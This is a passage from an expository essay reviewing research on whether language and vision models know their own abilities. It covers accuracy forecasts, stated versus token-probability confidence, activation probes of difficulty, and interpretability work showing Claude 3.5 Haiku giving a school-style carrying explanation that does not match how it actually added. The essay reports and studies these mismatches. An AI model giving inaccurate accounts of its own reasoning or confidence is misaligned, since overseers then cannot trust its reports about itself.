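| Expert-level questions | 57% | 58% | 88% |
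| Visual maths | 52% | 57% | 82% |

To control for how hard each kind of task is for vision models in general, Kim and Moon calculated the partial correlation between a model's forecasts and its accuracy, holding the other models' average accuracy fixed. For GLM-4.6V-Flash it was 0.33, but with only 11 kinds of task, a correlation that high would occur by chance about one time in six. The average across the 26 open models, which is more reliable, was 0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28.

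Another control replaced each model's forecasts with forecasts other models had made about themselves. These scored −0.01, and the interval for the difference between this score and the models' own just included zero. With different example questions, the models' own score fell to between 0.02 and 0.05. The models may have a little self-knowledge, but the forecasts give no good evidence of it.

The models had individual strengths and weaknesses to report. About 20% of the variation in accuracy came from models doing better or worse on a kind of task than expected from its general difficulty and their overall accuracy. Sampling noise was too small to explain most of that 20%.

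### Why models expected to reason better than they see

Half of that individual variation was in how strong models were at perception (counting, text recognition, recognising attributes and finding small details) relative to reasoning (visual maths, expert-level questions and reading values off charts). On average, the models' forecasts were 7 points higher for reasoning than for perception, while their accuracy was 10 points higher for perception. For 14 of the 26 models, the forecasts correctly indicated whether the model leaned further towards perception or towards reasoning than other models did, compared with an average of 13 for random guessing.

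The 7-point error probably doesn't come from repeating what people find hard. Kim and Moon tested no people, but most people surely find it easier to count skiers or read a sign than to solve competition geometry or college exam questions. A model that repeated what people find hard would have correctly predicted that it would do better on perception than on reasoning.

The common belief that AI is good at maths and bad at seeing fits the error that Kim and Moon found better. Much current writing about AI, including the paper by Kelly and colleagues, contrasts brilliant results in mathematics with failures at simple tasks, but it is judging both relative to people. A model can be worse than people at reading small text and still read it more accurately than it solves competition problems. If a model has learned the common belief and turns it directly into percentages, it will make Kim and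 Moon's error.

Some replies do look copied from text about AI. Three Mistral models often predicted 0% and added that they could not process images. They can, though earlier text-only chatbots could not. If they predicted 0% mostly on perception tasks, that would also explain some of the 7-point gap.

When Kim and Moon asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead of "you", the forecasts picked the kind that was harder for the model itself in 59% of pairs, up from 52%. This is evidence against at least the simplest form of the AI-text explanation, because a model that was already describing AI systems in general should have given much the same answers to both questions. However, the difference is small. The two wordings could also lead the model to draw on different writing about AI, since "you" may suggest a chatbot and "vision-language model" a research paper.

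Popular beliefs about AI vision have also varied. For *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), researchers asked people to predict the answers of Vicki, telling them only that it was an AI trained to answer questions about images. People expected Vicki to answer counting questions correctly quite often, although such systems were bad at counting. Training text therefore probably contains both an older belief that computers count well and a newer one that they see badly.

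The example questions probably also misled the models. Kim and Moon shuffled the questions of each kind and used the first two short ones as examples, and short questions can make a kind look easier than it is. One "expert-level" example asked which letter in a picture represented oxygen, and one for visual maths asked for the time on a clock. The examples for text recognition included a CAPTCHA, a distorted code designed to be hard for machines to read. Other sets of examples raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 52% to between 58% and 68%. So surface cues explain some of the wrong order, but the models still did far worse than a ranking based on other models' results, which put 94% of pairs in the right order.

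The models apparently didn't try the examples before forecasting. Kim and Moon compared examples that a model had previously answered correctly twice, once or not at all. The average forecast was about 84% for all three groups.

Forecasts for degraded images were poor too. Every open model underestimated how much accuracy it would lose as a photo contained more objects, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for 1 to 3. When large parts of an image were covered up, most overestimated the loss, often predicting zero accuracy even though random guesses on multiple-choice questions are sometimes right. People also find it harder to count 40 objects than 3, so copying human difficulty would have improved the counting forecasts.

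### Learning from marked answers

Models forecast their scores more accurately when they are shown their earlier results. Kim and Moon added a record of 15 earlier answers to the prompt, each marked right or wrong, and the average forecasting error fell from 22 points to 12. Without the marks, it fell only to 19. But models also relied on records that were not theirs. When Kim and Moon gave a model another model's record and presented it as the model's own, its forecast moved 5.4 points towards the other model's score for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

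They then fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on types of task not used in training. Gemma-4-31B overestimated its accuracy by 12.8 points before the training and underestimated it by 0.9 points afterward. When they trained it on a less accurate model's results instead, it underestimated its accuracy by 9.1 points. Training on its own results therefore taught the model something about its own accuracy.

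Training the three models on their own results didn't teach them which unfamiliar kinds would be hard for them. Given two such kinds, they picked the one they did better on in 48%, 53% and 68% of pairs, while predictions based on other models' average accuracy were right in at least 94%. The partial correlation for the model that reached 68% also rose after training, but it rose by the same amount when Kim and Moon trained that model on the results of a model with nearly opposite strengths.

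### Estimates before and after twenty sketches

Kim and Moon had no human group to compare with the models. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that included one, based on the drawing game Pictionary. In May and June 2024, 164 people and two chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches depicted. Beforehand, they practised on five other sketches, learned the correct answers, and then estimated how many of the 20 they would get right. After guessing all 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

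| Average out of 20 | People | ChatGPT-4 (30 runs) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected beforehand | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Correct | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |

Comparing ChatGPT's forecast with Gemini's suggests that ChatGPT's accuracy may not reflect good self-knowledge. Both chatbots gave estimates fairly close to the human estimate. ChatGPT's was accurate because it happened to be about as good as people at the task, but Gemini was much worse, and its forecast was ten times too high. Gemini also had evidence against its forecast. If the practice sketches were about as hard as the others, it would have got none of the five right in nearly four runs out of five.

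ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses is ambiguous in the same way. It separated right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence did. But ChatGPT and people tended to have trouble recognising the same words (their success rates correlated at 0.87), so confidence based on how hard each word is for people would have predicted well which guesses were right for both.

People's second estimates were more accurate than their first, while both chatbots' were less accurate. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast episode about the study, Oppenheimer attributes the difference to people's sense of how easy or hard a task is as they do it, which the chatbots appear to lack. Another possibility is that a chatbot's own earlier answers mislead it, since the conversation contains 20 guesses and no corrections by the end of the game.

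In *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, Ding, Ni and Bi (2025) found some support for this. They asked Qwen2.5-VL for its confidence either together with its answer or in a second turn. On one set of questions, the share of answers that were both wrong and confident rose from 14% to 67% when they asked about confidence in the second turn. It rose less on another set and not at all on a third.

### Confidence in words and in probabilities

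Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without asking for it. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens of its reply had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) is a typical probability per token, and a low value means the model gave much of the probability to other tokens. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) calls such measures implicit confidence, and calls the confidence a model states in words explicit.

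Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, with no feedback, and averaged this probability. Its partial correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.26 (interval 0.18 to 0.34), and was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. The correlation rose to 0.36 when they used all the questions of each kind. It was −0.01 when they used other models' probabilities on the same questions, so the original correlation didn't just reflect how hard the questions looked. But when Kim and Moon asked the models, right after each answer, how likely it was to be correct, the correlation for this stated confidence was only 0.13.

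The models couldn't use this signal in their forecasts, because it arises while a model works on a particular image. Kim and Moon also examined three models' internal activity just before a forecast, looking for information about each model's individual weaknesses. They found none that they couldn't also get from other models' activity, but their data were limited, so they don't rule it out.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a larger gap between stated confidence and probabilities on single answers. Two small models identified food in 100 photographs and in blurred, darkened and compressed versions of them. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition, even when severe darkening reduced its accuracy from 99% to 22%.

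Ferdous measured discrimination as the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. On moderately darkened photos, stated confidence scored 0.61 and token probability 0.92. But the paper's title is too strong, because the model made only about eight errors on those photos and one on the clean photos. In severe darkness, where it made 78 errors, token probability scored 0.62 and stated confidence 0.68. Token probability measures how strongly the model favors an answer, and a model that misreads a dark image may strongly favor a wrong one.

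A signal like this could plausibly fail to show up in what a model says. When a model picks a token, the next step receives the token but not the probability it had. Traces of that uncertainty may remain in the network's earlier activity, which later steps can use, but the model has to learn to turn them into a number. People often write "90% sure" without having estimated a probability, and Ferdous suggests that small models have learned the phrase as a stock response.

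Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning before it. They measured Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence just before and just after phrases in its reasoning such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of cases the confidence moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it didn't generally tend to fall. When they hid all the model's reasoning from it, its confidence went up.

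Training for better calibration can make this worse. Yang and colleagues also studied a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to state calibrated confidence. When Yang's team replaced the model's description of the image with a different one, its confidence barely changed in 82% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the original model. A model can be perfectly calibrated while always stating the same confidence, so such training need not teach it to examine its own work.

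Answer probabilities therefore meet only half of the definition of a self-model: they track facts about the particular model but have little influence on what it reports. They also did poorly when Kim and Moon simulated a model that passes its worst kinds of question to a stronger system. Kim and Moon scored each way of ranking the kinds on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the ideal order gets 1. Ranking by answer probability, with five questions per kind, scored 0.11, while ranking by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

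Kim and Moon first tried to put the signal into words by training Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its own ungraded answers. For degraded images, its forecasts then followed its individual losses of accuracy better than after training on other models' results. But a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did about as well when they trained it to read the same answers, so whatever Qwen3.5-9B had learned to report was also available to an outside predictor in the text.

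## Problems that are hard for people and problems that are hard for the model

Large numbers of students have already taken school exams and competitions, so their results allow a firmer comparison with people than Kim and Moon's visual tests do. Researchers can use those results to check whether a model's internal activity and its ratings of difficulty track what is hard for people or what is hard for the model.

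Test designers commonly measure difficulty for people with item response theory, which uses a record of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance.

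Unlike a person, a model can take the same question 50 times afresh, so researchers usually measure difficulty for a model by its success rate, the share of its attempts that are correct. A few attempts give only a rough measure. A model with a true success rate of 90% will get five out of five right 59% of the time, and will then look the same as a model that never fails.

Questions that are hard for people can be easy for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* treated 21 models as a class of students and fitted the Rasch model to their answers on four exams to estimate how difficult each question was for them. The rank correlation between these estimates and the difficulties for real students was only 0.13 on a medical licensing exam and 0.39 on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admission test. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were difficult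 for fewer than one model in ten. On every exam, at most 1.3% of questions were easy for students but too hard for most of the models. Nearly all the questions on which students and models differed were therefore hard for people and easy for models, but a good test of self-knowledge also needs the opposite kind.

Newer models also solve some problems that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

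### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

As a model reads a problem, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on these numbers. It computes a weighted sum,

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the h's are the activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on problems of known difficulty. The researchers then test the probe on problems that it has not seen. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method.

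Researchers deliberately use simple linear probes because a more flexible predictor could reach high accuracy through complicated combinations that match no single direction in the activations (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026). However, a linear probe can miss information stored in another form (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on the information (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

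A model's activations can predict which problems it will fail even when that information affects neither what the model does nor what it says about itself. Probes test only whether the activations predict failure.

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 open models. One set of 500 problems came from the AMC, US school mathematics competitions, with difficulties calculated from human contestants' results. Another 500 came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with difficulties calculated from language models' results. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human-based difficulties and 0.58 with the model-based ones. The lowest-scoring model tested on the AMC problems reached 0.82, well above the best score on GSM8K.

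Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode how hard a problem is for people much better than how hard it is for language models. But the human difficulties are for competition problems and the model-based ones are for school word problems, which may simply be harder to rank. The model-based difficulties came from other models' results on a public leaderboard, so they are weak evidence of which problems the probed model fails. They also overlap with human difficulty, since *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which produced both sets, found that they agreed well with people's judgements of which problem was harder.

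In the same study, Lugoloobi and Russell trained new probes after every step of reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Reinforcement learning has the model practise problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model's accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty stayed as accurate or improved, while those for model-based difficulty got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to half. After controlling for overall progress in training, they found that steps with a better human-difficulty probe tended to have higher test accuracy, while steps with a better model-difficulty probe had slightly lower accuracy.

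This could happen without any loss of self-knowledge, because the model-based difficulties are a fixed record of what other models got wrong and may describe the trained model less accurately as it improves. The evidence also comes from only one training run of this model. Each step in that run closely resembles the one before, so the reported significance levels probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

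### Predicting the model's own success

A later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), removed the main weakness of this comparison. It measured difficulty for people and difficulty for the model on the same AMC problems, and it based the model's difficulty on the success rate of the model being probed. Lugoloobi and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read each problem but before it had written anything. They also trained a predictor that saw only which words each problem contained, to test how well surface cues alone could predict difficulty.

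| Rank correlation on AMC problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, from activations | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, from words | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Own success rate, from activations | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Own success rate, from words | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

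The two studies' results are compatible, although one reports that models encode model difficulty poorly and the other that they encode their own failures. In both, probes predicted human difficulty better than model difficulty. The earlier study tested whether probes could predict other models' failures, on a different set of problems, and the later one tested whether they could predict the model's own. A correlation of 0.64 with the model's own success rate is substantial, even if the correlation with human difficulty is higher.

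The high figures for human difficulty are also less impressive because a predictor based on the words in a problem got most of the way to 0.87. Words predicted the model's own success much less well, and the activations improved on them by about as much as they did for human difficulty, or more.

Some of the gap between the two kinds of difficulty is probably noise. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B only five attempts at each problem, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. At high reasoning it got 84% of the AMC problems right, so many problems must have tied at five out of five. Such ties lower the highest score any predictor could reach, which could account for part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increased.

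Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that extra reasoning made it harder to predict whether the model would pass or fail. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the chance that the probe ranked a passed problem above a failed one fell from 0.78 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. However, most of that fall came from AIME 2025, a benchmark of 30 problems, only two of which the model failed at high reasoning. On the largest benchmark, the score stayed at about 0.85. On AMC, it fell from 0.79 to 0.69, which is better evidence of a decline than the AIME result because the AMC data include hundreds of failures.

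The most important result for the human-text explanation is that the probe trained on the model's own success predicted its failures better than human difficulty did, at all three levels of reasoning. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty also fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. So the activations contain information about what is hard for AI that differs from what is hard for people. This information may not be specific to this model, because the comparison doesn't test whether other models' activations would predict its failures equally well.

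### Whether the model uses the information

If a difficulty signal influences a model's behaviour, changing the signal should change the behaviour. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this by adding or subtracting the probe's direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it worked. Pushing the model towards "easy" raised its accuracy at every level of difficulty, while pushing it towards "hard" mostly lowered its accuracy on medium and hard problems. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a meaningless word until it ran out of space, while the model pushed towards "easy" wrote some code and reached the right answer.

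The direction clearly affects behaviour, but perhaps not because it represents difficulty. Many kinds of disturbance might break a repetitive loop, and Lugoloobi and Russell do not report a comparison with equally large pushes in random directions.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, did include such controls. They found attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) that responded differently to easy and hard mathematics problems. They strengthened some of these heads and weakened others in three models, and measured the effect with a separately trained probe. Changes meant to make problems look easier moved the probe's reading in the expected direction in all three models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, altering randomly chosen heads had a larger effect than altering the selected ones. Changes meant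 to make problems look harder lengthened the answers of Llama 3.1 by 289 tokens, relative to altering heads of similar activity, and shortened those of a distilled DeepSeek model by 101. If these heads do represent difficulty, that information affects different models in different ways.

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find harder, even when it could solve them reliably. They infer that the model allocates computation according to how hard a problem is for people rather than for the model itself. The reasoning may instead be longer because these problems take more steps for anyone who solves them.

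The researchers used the probes to build a router that sent each problem to one of five models or reasoning settings. It matched the accuracy of the best of the five on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost. Only the router acted on the information from the probes, so this result doesn't show whether models act on their own confidence without stating it. Experimenters can test that by letting models decline to answer.

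### Ratings of difficulty in words

Probes can predict how hard a problem is for people much more accurately than models do when asked. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, the models saw each question with its correct answer and rated how hard it would be for students. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results, and the best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44. On the AMC problems, probes reached 0.88.

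Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that models represent human difficulty well but struggle to express it. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison between probes and the models' stated estimates favors the probes. The exams were different, and the SAT questions had only three levels of difficulty. More importantly, the probes were trained on hundreds of problems with known difficulties, while the models had to estimate difficulty without any such examples. A fairer test would use the same problems to train a model to state difficulty.

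The student study also tested whether models foresee their own errors. Each model answered the questions in a separate session, without seeing the correct answers, and the study checked whether the model had rated the ones it got wrong as harder. The chance that a wrongly answered question had a higher rating than a correctly answered one was 0.56 on average, and 0.67 for GPT-5. The study describes this as a critical lack of introspection.

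That conclusion doesn't follow, because the models rated how hard the questions were for students, not for themselves. A model with excellent self-knowledge could judge that most students would get a medical question wrong and that it would find the same question trivial. Student difficulty and model difficulty were only weakly related on these exams, so even perfect ratings for students would have predicted the models' errors poorly. The result is a good reason not to use such ratings to find a model's weak points, but it doesn't show whether models can report their own difficulties accurately.

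*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of graduate economics tasks from 1 to 10 without solving them. The models identified the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to their own success rates.

### Ranking questions by one's own difficulty

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave 15 models sets of four exam questions, with the answers, and asked each model to rank the questions by how hard they would be for the model itself. Each model then answered the questions separately. The true ranking counted questions the model got right as easier than those it got wrong. Among questions with the same result, those that took fewer tokens counted as easier. The score was the share of pairs that the model put in the right order, so guessing would average 50%.

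Large models scored about 70% and small ones about 60%. Reasoning models scored no higher than the others (68.3% versus 68.7%), though they answered more of the questions correctly.

Most of these pairs had little to do with whether the model answered correctly. The reasoning models answered about 88% of the questions correctly and their counterparts about 80%. If errors fell at random, both questions in a pair would have had the same outcome in about 79% and 68% of cases respectively, and their order would have depended only on the number of tokens. A model could do fairly well by predicting that a mathematics problem takes more writing than a geography question. Ezra and colleagues don't report how well a person or another model could predict the order, so it is unclear whether 70% is better.

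The researchers also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably fail, give the correct answer and explain why it would fail. Nearly all the models wrote questions that they then answered correctly. One small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might pick Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a question about the exact value of the gravitational constant and explained that it would have to recall very precise digits, a reason that a person could equally give. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a question about which common berry is not botanically a berry. It gave the everyday use of the word in its training data as the reason it would fail, which resembles what people write about AI.

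The request is harder than it looks, because the model has to know the answer to a question it will answer incorrectly. A model could do this by choosing two large primes, multiplying them, and asking for the factors of the product. No model tried anything like this or objected that the request was contradictory. The test was informal and unscored, but it is one of the few in which models had to find a divergent item themselves.

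### Comparing self-ratings with an outside rating

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. One reason may be that 37% of confidence ratings were a perfect 10, and identical ratings can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Only 6% of effort ratings were at the most favourable end of the scale.

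Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rated how hard each question would be for a language model and, in a separate run, for a college graduate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then fitted the equation

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × difficulty for AI + β₂ × difficulty for people + β₃ × self-rating)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same curve as in the Rasch model. If β₃ is not zero, the self-rating predicts something that the outside ratings miss. To measure how much, they compared the fit with and without the self-rating, using a pseudo-R² that runs from 0 for no improvement on the model's average success rate to 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives the average gain from adding each self-rating. For comparison, the third column controls only for the length of the question and the answer.

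| Tasks | Self-rating | Gain after controlling for length | For difficulty for people | For difficulty for AI | For both difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Effort | 0.088 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Standard | Ability | 0.061 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Standard | Confidence | 0.058 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Hard | Effort | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Hard | Ability | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
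| Hard | Confidence | 0.067 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Controlling for both kinds of difficulty shrank the predictive gains from the self-ratings by 83% to 93%, so nearly all the useful information in them was available to a different model that had only read the question. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the self-ratings largely keep their predictive value, because most of them remained statistically significant, but with this much data even a small effect can be significant.

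On the standard tasks, difficulty for people explained less of the self-ratings' value than difficulty for AI did. This counts somewhat against the human-text explanation and fits a general sense of what is hard for AI systems. But the ratings of difficulty for people are Opus's guesses, and such guesses were unreliable in the student study. With real human results, the second control might have removed more of the self-ratings' value.

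The small gain that remains could be self-knowledge, or it could be ordinary difficulty that Opus misjudged. The models also gave these ratings after answering, so they could have used signs of trouble in their answers that an outside observer could also see. But the control for AI difficulty would also remove any real self-knowledge a model has about weaknesses it shares with other AI systems.

Effort ratings also seem largely shared between models, like the generic self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar found. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating, agreement between the 12 rankings was 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, far higher than for any other rating on the standard tasks. But larger models tended to report less effort on the same tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 on the standard ones, which suggests that the overall level of the ratings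 depends on the model, even if the order of the tasks mostly doesn't.

Some models gave informative ratings but made little use of them. In another part of the experiment, the models reflected on effort, ability or confidence before deciding whether to answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and a Qwen reasoning model gave better ratings when they considered effort or ability, but they remained poor at declining the questions they would get wrong.

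### What stated confidence follows

Conversely, a model can contain information that is missing from its output. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 models with confidence calculated from their answer probabilities. On individual questions, the two were only weakly related on average, though more closely on easier questions.

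*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked in the activations for a reason that a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Linear probes explained up to 55% of the variation in the model's accuracy and up to 85% of the variation in the confidence it would state. But the two probes used almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is consistent with the model having information about its accuracy but basing its stated confidence on something else. It isn't proof, because activations are correlated with each other, so probes with unrelated weights can still make related predictions.

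A model's stated confidence may describe what it is about to do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence in four models predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that internal confidence signals drive abstention, although the activations it examined separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, at 0.59 where guessing gives 0.5. A model could therefore report quite accurately how ready it is to answer while having little information about whether the answer is correct.

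## Asking a model how it added two numbers

A model can also reach the same answers as people by a different method. Most people learn at school to add numbers such as 36 and 59 from right to left: 6 plus 9 is 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9. If a model adds in some other way but says it used this method, its account matches human text better than it matches the model's own calculation. To test this, researchers first have to find out how the model adds, which they can't do by counting right answers.

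Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found two main paths working in parallel. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other path finds only the last digit, detecting that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and looking up, as if in a memorised table, that such sums end in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. In this account, the model does not carry a 1 from the units column to the tens column, because the size estimate already covers the whole sum.

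The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word. It answered 95, and they asked it to say briefly how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features active as when it was given only the addition problem, so the chat had not made it switch to the school method.

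Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by simulating explanations in its training text, but learning to add through a separate process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary, adds that the model had to learn mental arithmetic without written hints of this kind. This is the human-text explanation. The AI-text explanation is less plausible here, since there was probably little writing about how language models add when Anthropic trained Haiku. The training data for newer models may include this finding, so a correct description of the two paths from one of them would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

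### How researchers traced the calculation

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they usually respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using up to 30 million simpler units, called features. Only a few hundred features are active at any one token, and many respond to something a person can name. To study addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

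An attribution graph maps how the active features influenced each other on a single prompt. The influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active *s* is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Researchers can therefore start from the answer, 95, find the features that contributed most to it, then find what contributed most to those, and so on back to the digits in the prompt.

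Because the graph describes the substitute network, the researchers also have to check it against the real model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by reversing the activity of selected features and observing what changed. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would have given 92, so they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. This independence is more informative than the exact answers. It is evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens digit depends on the result of the units column.

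The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. When Haiku completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", and the prediction changed to 1998.

The method has serious limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. In Haiku, the substitute network's average reconstruction error was about 22%, and the researchers fill such gaps with error terms that they can't interpret. They also hold the model's attention fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. The checks usually change many features at once, at whichever layers give the largest effect, so they confirm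 only the outline of a mechanism. Some of these problems are less severe for addition than for most tasks, because researchers can see exactly which sums activate each feature. But the error terms could still contain a carrying mechanism that the features don't capture.

### Other evidence on how models add

Researchers using other methods have also found that other models don't appear to add and subtract the way schools teach. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models, including Llama3-8B. They replaced the activity of single neurons with activity from a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result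 is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of every number in that range. For 226 − 68, many such rules each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor recall memorised sums.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, do find an algorithm, but not one that schools teach. In three open models of similar size, they found that the activations for a number *a* lie close to a shape built from

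a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first term places the number on a line, and each pair of the others places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Adding two numbers then means adding angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with ten positions, 36 sits at 6 and 59 at 9. Turning the hand nine places on from 6 brings it past 0 to 5, which is the last digit of 95, and there is nothing to carry.

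Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, uses this shape. They gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the shape for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's own activations for the right number.

The two studies disagree about whether models add using one algorithm or a collection of rules. Ameisen and colleagues see overlap with both, since Haiku's features include simple rules but also resemble rough and precise versions of the clock calculation. Neither description includes carrying a 1, so neither supports Haiku's explanation of how it added the numbers.

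### Whether the model could also have carried the one

Two descriptions of the same process can both be true if they are at different levels. For example, a computer can be sorting a list of names and switching transistors on and off. Similarly, "I carried the 1" would be a true higher-level description of Haiku's addition if something inside the model played the role of a carry, however the model computed it.

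Other models do contain information about carries. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that linear probes could read carries, sums and individual digits from the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, in an orderly sequence. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found something closer to a real carry in Qwen3-4B, which they had add three ten-digit numbers. At each digit, the model appears to estimate a quantity that they call the carry potential,

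Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. The estimate is noisy, and the model tends to make mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. "I carried the 1" would be a reasonable summary of this process, although people don't estimate 1.5 and round it down.

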